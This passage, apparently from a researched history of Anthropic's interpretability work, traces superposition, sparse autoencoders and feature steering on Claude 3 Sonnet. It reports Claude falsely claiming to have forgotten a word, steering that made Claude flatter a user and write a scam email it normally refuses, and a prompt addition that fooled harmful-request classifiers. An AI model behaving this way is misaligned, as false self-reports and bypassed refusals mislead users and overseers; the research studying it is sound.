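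Elhage and colleagues found that the values clustered as sparsity changed, rather than varying smoothly. The clusters were at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which has eight corners). Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, the physics problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to be as far apart as possible. Arranging features in the toy model is a similar problem, because directions that point away from each other interfere less. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to the toy model.

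The models tended to give perpendicular directions to features that always appeared together, and opposite directions to features that never appeared together. This agrees with the earlier guess about cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

The model also fit fewer features than the exponential figure suggests. At a given sparsity, doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features the model learned, and results from compressed sensing imply a similar limit. A model can still hold far more features than dimensions if the features are rare enough.

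### Calculating with overlapping features

Storage alone wouldn't explain polysemantic neurons in an MLP layer, which has to compute something. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a model with a layer of neurons to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. A ReLU neuron can handle only one sign, so the exact solution uses two neurons per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

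With three features and six neurons, the model learned the exact solution, which uses two neurons per feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, that solution has room for only 20 features. When features were often active, each neuron responded to one feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons each responded to several of the less important ones. Eventually every neuron was polysemantic, but the model still computed useful approximations.

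At intermediate levels, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron appears to respond to one feature when it fires strongly and to several when it fires weakly. Researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models, and it is also why the test used for SoLU could mislead.

Interference also means that a small change to several inputs at once can produce a large false reading of an important feature. As superposition increased, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to deliberate changes of this kind.

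### From neurons to directions

Contributors to the Circuits thread could often read features off single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* offered an explanation for why this works in some parts of a model and fails in others. In an MLP layer, the activation function encourages features to line up with neurons, but superposition works against this because there are more features than neurons. In the residual stream, whose entries have no fixed meaning, nothing encourages features to line up with individual entries.

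If the superposition hypothesis is right, choosing better axes doesn't solve the problem, because a space with 768 dimensions has only 768 perpendicular axes and a model may be using many more directions than that. The team therefore took the direction, rather than the neuron, as its unit of analysis. Its aim didn't change, but it no longer had a method for finding its units, since the architecture specifies a model's neurons but not its directions.

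This also mattered for safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, because only a complete list could support a claim that some harmful mechanism is absent. They hoped to show, for example, that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. They expected even a safe model to have such a feature, since a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behavior too. Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable. If a researcher looks for deception by comparing an activation's direction with earlier examples of deceptive behavior, unrelated features can overlap enough to produce a false match.

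### How far the toy results reach

The toy results themselves are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced some of the main experiments, and those at OpenAI had little trouble doing so. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between phases depend a good deal on the activation function.

The toy data contained sparse features by design, and most of the experiments had more features than dimensions. The experiments show what a small network does under those conditions, but they give only indirect evidence about whether language models face them. They also used unlimited data, so the models never saw the same examples often enough to memorize them. A few months later, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied toy models trained on limited data in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*.

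As evidence of superposition in real networks, Elhage and colleagues pointed to earlier observations that fit the theory. The same layer often contains both clean and polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect more specific and presumably rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are extremely polysemantic, and that layer may have to distinguish very rare cases, such as "die" in different languages.

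All of this fits superposition but doesn't rule out other explanations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause of it. A model could have no more features than neurons and store them in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, but the features wouldn't interfere with each other. Nonlinear representations could also produce polysemantic neurons.

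The doubt persisted after the hypothesis became the basis for much of the field's work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it was unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful in practice. In 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that even the original example of cars and dogs was a misreading.

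### Three ways out

*Toy Models of Superposition* ended with three possible strategies:

1. Build models that have no superposition.
2. Take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete basis afterwards, meaning a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions.
3. Combine the two by changing the model enough to make the dictionary easier to find.

Superposition can easily be removed from a toy model by adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, but this raises the loss. In a language model, the loss could rise a lot. Many features must be very rare, since models store facts about people who are relevant to perhaps one token in many millions, and a model that gave each such feature its own neuron would need far more neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible solution in mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some blocks of neurons for each token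 and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. They expected such models to have less superposition, but didn't know how far this approach could reduce it.

A dictionary found afterwards leaves the model's performance alone, and the difficulty moves to the analysis. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and training no longer helps to separate them. Formally, researchers would collect the activations from many tokens as the rows of a matrix H and look for two matrices such that

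H ≈ AB

Each row of B is a feature's direction, and each row of A lists how strongly the features are active on one token. A has to consist mostly of zeros, because otherwise countless sets of directions would reproduce the same activations. For a large language model, H could have millions of columns, one per neuron, and billions of rows, and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many directions as there are neurons. "Toy Models of Superposition" called this a massive engineering challenge, unlike the ones AI laboratories were used to.

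A mixed strategy could reduce superposition slightly, which might make the dictionary easier to find. Training settles on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, and small changes near that minimum have almost no effect on the loss, so developers should be able to make a slight reduction without noticeably increasing it.

SoLU had already shown that features can remain in superposition despite an architectural constraint, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same result for many later attempts. The team set aside the architectural approach and tried the second strategy in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on the smallest transformer that has an MLP layer.

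## 2023: Dictionary learning on a one-layer model

After SoLU, the team tried a more radical way to build models without superposition. Brian Chen, one of its researchers, trained one-layer transformers to have activations so sparse that usually only one neuron was active at a time. Features can't overlap in a layer where only one neuron is active, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

In "Towards Monosemanticity", published in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and the feature determines the next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct token a probability of p. A clean neuron and a mixed one then compare as follows:

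| Neuron fires on | Probability given to the correct token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 for A; ⅓ for B, C and D | ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 |
| A and B | ½ for every feature | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The mixed neuron has the lower loss, so training favors it even though nothing overlaps. This result depends on the loss function, because both neurons would have a loss of 0.5 under the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. But language models aren't trained on squared error. In a very sparse network, the same tradeoff applies to each neuron on the inputs where it fires.

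Chen and Olah described two unusual neurons in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first, in a sparse model, fired on "it's", on "and/" and on phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished these contexts, but the model could still tell them apart by combining the neuron with the rest of the residual stream. To prevent this, the researchers passed only the MLP layer's output forward, which severely hurt performance. One neuron in the new model fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model predicted words like "was" after a weak firing and "acy" after a strong one. Features encoded by firing strength are harder to work with than features in superposition, because they are no longer directions. The team abandoned the architectural approach.

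### Where the method came from

Dictionary learning was already an established technique. In 1997, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the visual cortex uses a sparse code with more elements than dimensions. By 2011, researchers were training sparse autoencoders on images and finding features such as edges, according to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). Others had applied related methods to word embeddings and, in 2021, to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer.

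The most direct precursor came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture. In their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from known features and found that a very simple autoencoder could recover the features. The method worked poorly on real models, according to *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, which also mentions that Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had reproduced the result on artificial data. Bricken and colleagues credit the Conjecture researchers with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches in parallel.

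Anthropic's team first tried dictionary learning on small networks that classify handwritten digits, found this harder than expected, and moved to language models. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, the team called dictionary learning its "top contender" and planned a large, systematic test that would either find superposition in real models or be strong evidence against the approach.

The team preferred autoencoders to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because autoencoders scale to billions of activations and are only about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger algorithm might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot access. However, autoencoders were more sensitive to their training settings.

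### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input x is the list of values that the MLP layer's neurons take for one token. The autoencoder processes it in three steps:

1. **Center.** It subtracts a bias b, a fixed list of numbers that training adjusts.
2. **Encode.** For each feature i in the dictionary, it measures how far the result extends along a detecting direction eᵢ, adds an offset cᵢ, and replaces negative values with zero. This gives the feature's strength, fᵢ.
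3. **Decode.** It multiplies each strength by that feature's dictionary direction dᵢ, adds up the results, and adds the bias back.

In symbols, with m features,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

In the earlier formula H ≈ AB, the strengths correspond to A and the dictionary directions to B. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. Researchers choose the dictionary size m and the penalty λ in advance. They also fix the length of every dᵢ at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

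The detecting direction eᵢ can differ from the dictionary direction dᵢ. Bricken and colleagues found that when several features had similar dictionary directions, their detecting directions were further apart, which helped the autoencoder distinguish them.

In a simple example, the layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions at 120 degrees to one another: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The biases and offsets are zero, and each detecting direction equals its dictionary direction. The activation (2, 0) gives readings of 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into strengths of 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly.

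The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all give (2, 0). Their reconstruction error is the same, but the penalty is smallest for the first. With λ = 0.1, their losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The penalty also means that training tends to underestimate strengths slightly. Lowering the first strength from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of only 0.0025 and reduces the penalty by 0.005.

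The autoencoder does worse when two features are active together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). The readings are 1, 1 and −2, so the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half the original activation. A slower algorithm that searched for the best strengths would come much closer. As in the toy models of 2022, such errors matter less when features are rarely active together.

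### Dead features

During training, some of the autoencoder's features stop firing on any input. The ReLU then blocks the signal that would correct them, and they waste space in the dictionary. Bricken and Adly Templeton dealt with this by resampling, at four points in the first 100,000 training steps, every feature that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They replaced the feature's dictionary direction with an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and pointed its detecting direction the same way. They made the detecting direction a fifth of the usual length so that the feature would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others.

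Resampling reduced the problem but did not solve it. In the 4,096-feature dictionary the team studied most closely, 168 features never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and the team considered such features an artifact of training.

### The Arabic feature

The model had one attention layer, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of public text, then trained dictionaries on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072. Apart from normalization, only a linear step follows the MLP layer, so the team could multiply a feature's direction by the remaining matrices to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. This extended the path expansion of 2021 to the MLP layer, where it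 had failed.

The team tested a few features in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% for the weakest firings to 98% for strong ones. The feature missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

The feature's effects on the output fit this description. The feature raised the scores of Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting them. When the researchers gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum, the model generated text that fit the feature's meaning. These effects are stronger evidence than the examples on which the feature fires, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, without information about how they affect the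 output.

No single neuron matched the Arabic script feature. The researchers checked the 20 inputs that most activated each neuron, and only one neuron had any Arabic script among them, in a single input. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a similar Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91. Features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 text passed similar checks. The researchers had chosen all four features because a computer can easily recognize the text they respond to.

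### Ratings of ordinary features

To assess typical features, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The earlier SoLU ratings had considered only strong firings, so Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of strengths. The median score for features was 12 out of 14. The median for neurons was 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron.

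The team also automated the test, using a method from OpenAI. Claude read examples of a feature firing and wrote an explanation. In a separate session, it used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new text. Its predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. It also judged whether a feature or neuron would make a given token more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

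A control experiment showed a weakness in the automated scores. The researchers shuffled the numbers in each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median score for predicted firings than the trained model's features. Many of them fired on a single token, which is easy to explain and predict. Human ratings were still higher for the trained model, and so were the automated scores once the researchers set single-token features aside. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, and the experiments on how features affect the output are stronger evidence.

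### How much of the layer the features explain

Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss increased. It rose 21% as much as it did when they deleted the layer's activations, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features and a low sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

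The reconstruction uses all the features, including those that nobody can explain, so the 79% figure doesn't measure how much of the layer the team understood. Comparison with a model whose layer has been deleted is also a very low bar. *Towards Monosemanticity* notes that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similar percentages. A stricter test would replace each feature's strength with a prediction based on its written explanation, but the team estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens.

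### Feature splitting

The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64 text. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Of the three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but when the researchers decoded the strings, they found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, and the team valued the method's ability to find such unexpected features.

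Other cases were harder to interpret. One large dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. The team believed that many of these were real, because different words follow "the" in different subjects, and a feature specific to one subject helps the model predict them more precisely. It conjectured that similar features form tight clusters and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. If so, a larger dictionary shows the same structure in finer detail, and choosing the right number of features matters less. The conjecture also changed the theory of superposition, because features in the 2022 toy models had mostly spread out evenly.

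The sparsity penalty may also produce splits by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes artificial data on which a random dictionary of 1,000 directions gets a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. A related problem is absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies with features for a word's first letter. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the penalty on the word "elephant" is 2λ. A single direction that combines them needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training can therefore move the information about the first letter into the "elephant" feature, and the "e" feature stops firing on that word. A researcher who relied on the "e" feature would have no warning of this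 gap, and a similar gap would be serious in a feature that is supposed to detect deception. Absorption gets worse in larger and sparser dictionaries.

### Parallel results and the decision to scale up

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported similar results from outside Anthropic in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They built on the Conjecture report and mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public models with several layers. Their autoencoder used the same directions to detect and reconstruct features. Its features got better automated scores than those from older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. They also traced which features in earlier layers activate a feature for closing parentheses.

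The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens its prediction is spread over, rose from 25 to 40. In MLP layers, so many features died that the dictionary sometimes had fewer live features than the layer had neurons. Anthropic's team had worked on an MLP layer, using separate detecting directions, resampling and far more data. The two papers therefore supported each other. Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, also reproduced Anthropic's core results on another one-layer model.

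By October, the team had features that people could read, that had the expected effects on the output, and that reappeared in a second model. It had lacked such features in May. For a typical feature, the closest match in the second transformer had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". As an AI company, Anthropic knew how to do engineering at scale. In January 2024, the team reset its priorities in light of the results.

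The claim about engineering went further than the evidence. In a deeper model, a feature's effect passes through later layers that aren't linear, so researchers can't calculate it just by multiplying matrices. The team also had no reliable measure of success. It had hoped to find a quantity that would show when a dictionary had the right number of features, but the one it found worked on artificial data and not on the transformer. The January update still left open whether features are the model's real units or just a useful description.

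The list of features was incomplete even for this small model, since larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer ones. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary 100 times as large as an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters, and warned that training it could cost more than training the model itself.

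## 2024: Dictionary learning on a production model, and doubts about its use

The one-layer transformer was only a research model. To help with safety, dictionary learning had to work on the large models that people talk to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it in May on the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model.

The method changed little from 2023, but the team applied it to the residual stream halfway through the model instead of to an MLP layer. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so the autoencoders take less compute to train. The researchers also expected to find more abstract features in the middle of the model. Finally, they suspected that large models spread single features over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream should contain the sum of what earlier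 layers contribute to such a feature, though it would still lack anything later layers add.

The team trained three dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, so the count of dead features may include some that work but respond to very rare things. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, meaning its squared error was at most 35% of the error from always returning the average activation.

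To decide how large a dictionary to train and for how long, the team used scaling laws, a method borrowed from language model training. The computation needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The researchers tried many combinations of the two and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of computation. This loss followed an approximate power law, falling by about the same percentage each time the computation doubled. As computation increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to choose how long to train the largest dictionary.

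Scaling laws show only how to lower the loss. Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have readable features. They had little confidence that the loss was the best measure of a dictionary's quality, but they had no better one.

### Splitting the autoencoder and shuffling the data

Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. If it were 4,096 numbers wide, the largest dictionary would have about 275 billion parameters, because each feature needs a detecting direction and a dictionary direction of that length. The autoencoders in earlier experiments could run on a single GPU, according to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers. For Sonnet, Adly Templeton split the autoencoder's matrices across several chips, so each stored and multiplied only a part.

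Shuffling the training data was a second problem. Neighboring tokens in a text have related activations, so the team had to shuffle activations from many texts together before training on them. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens, the amount used for the one-layer model, would fill about 66 terabytes, which is too much for an ordinary machine to shuffle in memory all at once. Jonathan Marcus and Tom Conerly built a shuffle that worked at the scale needed, and an Anthropic job advertisement mentions collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations.

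Much of the remaining work was routine software engineering. The team wrote a program to manage long chains of dependent jobs, made stored activations load faster, and adapted its feature displays for millions of features. At Conerly's urging, it also regularly retrained a standard set of autoencoders, which served as controls for new experiments and revealed when changes had accidentally broken the code.

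### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. To look for a concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations described that concept specifically.

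They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones almost never did. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

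Information can be present without a feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But the result meant that the complete list of features Elhage and colleagues had wanted in 2022 was out of reach. Templeton and colleagues thought they probably had orders of magnitude too few features, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

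### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

One feature in the largest dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest firings were on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text.

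To steer with a feature, the researchers first split the activation x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves behind. They then set the strength of feature k to a chosen value c, leave the error alone, and add the two parts back together. Everything except feature k cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fₖ) dₖ

where fₖ is the feature's original strength and dₖ its direction. The later layers then run as usual on x′. The team made this change at every token.

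When the researchers set the bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, the model brought up the bridge in response to almost any query.

This confirmed that the direction has the effect its label suggests, but at a strength that never occurs in normal use. The team usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features normally fire together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

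A feature for errors in code was a more demanding test. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in a set of walking directions. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers raised the feature's activation on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they made the activation strongly negative on code with a bug, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

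The researchers also checked whether the features merely duplicated neurons from earlier layers. Of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any earlier neuron. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside review, disputes the team's interpretation and calls the correlations remarkably high.

Features could also represent intermediate steps in a computation. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet answers "Sacramento". The five features whose removal most reduced the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a list of the most active features would have been a poor guide to the model's reasoning. Templeton and colleagues described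 the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting steps at the layer they studied.

### Features related to safety

The dictionaries contained features for deception, secrecy, flattery, backdoors in code, scam emails and biological weapons. Steering with several of them produced the matching behavior. With the flattery feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude called a user an unmatched genius after they claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses." With the scam feature raised, it wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

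In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its prompt. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

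None of this showed that Sonnet was deceptive or dangerous. Elhage and colleagues had expected in 2022 that even a safe model would have a feature for deception. Questions about Claude itself activated features for ghosts, confinement and AI that threatens humanity, but the last could be active because Claude was explaining that it is meant to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the important question was when such features activate, and that the features were plausibly useful for safety but had not been shown to be. They also had no rigorous way to measure how often a feature fails to activate on text that fits its description, which matters a great deal if the feature is used to detect danger.

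*EIS XIII* (2024), a critique published the same day as the paper, praised its experiments but criticized its lack of practical results. The critic had made ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier and thought it fell short of them. The critic had begun to worry that "safety washing" (research that mainly makes a company look safe) explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

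### Features as classifiers

The team then tested two practical uses. The first was detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. The usual method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using weights fitted to labeled examples. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared probes on raw activations with probes on features.

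The results depended on the test data and on how the researchers combined the tokens in a prompt. When they took each feature's highest strength in the prompt, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on prompts written by a language model. With Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. On those prompts, features from a dictionary trained mostly on biology data scored 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

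In a less encouraging control experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on only the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the others. The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. The researchers suspected that this had left a trace of every feature in the error, but they didn't test it.

Features were more helpful for finding a flaw in the data. One feature that pushed the classifier toward "harmless" fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, which happened to appear mostly in harmless training prompts. The researchers added each of three such instructions, including a request for 2,000 words with research quotes, separately to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that didn't use features, rated almost all of the 900 new prompts harmless. When the researchers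 looked for weaknesses in the raw activations instead, they came up with phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often.

### Measuring the effects of steering

The second use was reducing social bias. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported tests of 29 features on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. Steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge accuracy, which fell sharply outside that range. Two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. Raising the steering factor for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, though the overall score fell by only about 3%.

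Other effects were hard to predict. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13% when the researchers raised it from −5 to 5. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

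The team had chosen and labeled features by the text that activates them, but a feature's effect on the output may not match that text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had made the match look closer than it often is. In a small comparison, changing the prompt was about as effective and precise as steering. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and suggested studying how features work together in circuits.

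### Simple probes do better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test of features as classifiers. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), and they tested the probes on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They had expected features to help, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

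Ordinary linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, and autoencoder features did worse. Partly because of this result, Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of probing tasks. Even under difficult conditions, probes on features did not consistently beat simpler methods. Simple methods could also find accidental correlations and poor-quality data, which weakens the claim that features are especially suited to finding them. The advantage in Anthropic's study (0.96 against 0.90) may still be real, but it came from one subject and a dictionary specialized in that subject. The later tests give little reason to expect it elsewhere.

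Based on these results, the lead researchers also wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that an autoencoder's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness on practical tasks. If so, the larger dictionaries that the team had trained were not necessarily more useful, even if their loss was lower.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites some positive results from earlier studies, in which features helped remove bias from a classifier, or stop a model from writing regular expressions when labeled examples were scarce. But each study examined a single case, and some compared features with weaker alternatives than others did. Templeton and colleagues had also reported that features had an advantage when examples were scarce. In seven cases where steering with a feature worked, they built another direction from the same one or two examples that had led them to the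 feature. This direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. They acknowledged that with more examples it might match or outperform the feature.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The main reply to the negative results is that the tests used features for a task at which they have no special advantage. Training a probe for harmful intent requires examples of harmful intent, so the researcher must already know what to look for. Training a dictionary requires no labels, and researchers can form new hypotheses by examining its features. Without the features, Templeton and colleagues would not have thought to look for inner conflict in a model that falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe.

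This defense is reasonable, but it is also a large concession. If features were the model's real units, we might expect them to help with detection as well as discovery. Discovery is also much harder to score than detection, because nobody has a list of what there is to find.

By 2026, Anthropic's team was using features mostly this way. Its researchers typically began with a transcript in which a model had behaved worryingly, and looked for active features that might explain the behavior, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They could then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. According to Anthropic's June 2026 notes, this method has two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of these concern syntax or particular words.

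Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce the number of feature activations to read with a turn-averaged autoencoder. It averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and reconstructs only that average. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply gives 50,000 feature activations to read, while an averaged version with the same sparsity gives 100.

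They compared the two kinds on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model. In one example, the model had to name the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and wrongly answered 95. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

A Claude model judged the features on a larger set of turns. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from turn-averaged features and 95% of the time from ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words. But it chose the turn-averaged features as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features also worked on turns 150 times longer than the average training turn, which is useful for long transcripts. Averaging discards token order, however, so these features can't show how one step in a computation leads to the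 next.

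## 2024 to 2025: From lists of features to attribution graphs

By the middle of 2024, the team could list millions of features in a production model, but the lists didn't show how one feature leads to another. Olah took stock in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A year earlier, Olah would have called superposition the most important open problem. After the progress with dictionary learning, Olah saw five others between the team and a full account of a network:

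- Missing features: dictionaries contain only some of the features that a model uses.
- Cross-layer superposition: as the team already suspected, a model may spread one feature over several layers.
- Attention superposition: a model may also spread one kind of attention over several heads, so that no single head has a clear job.
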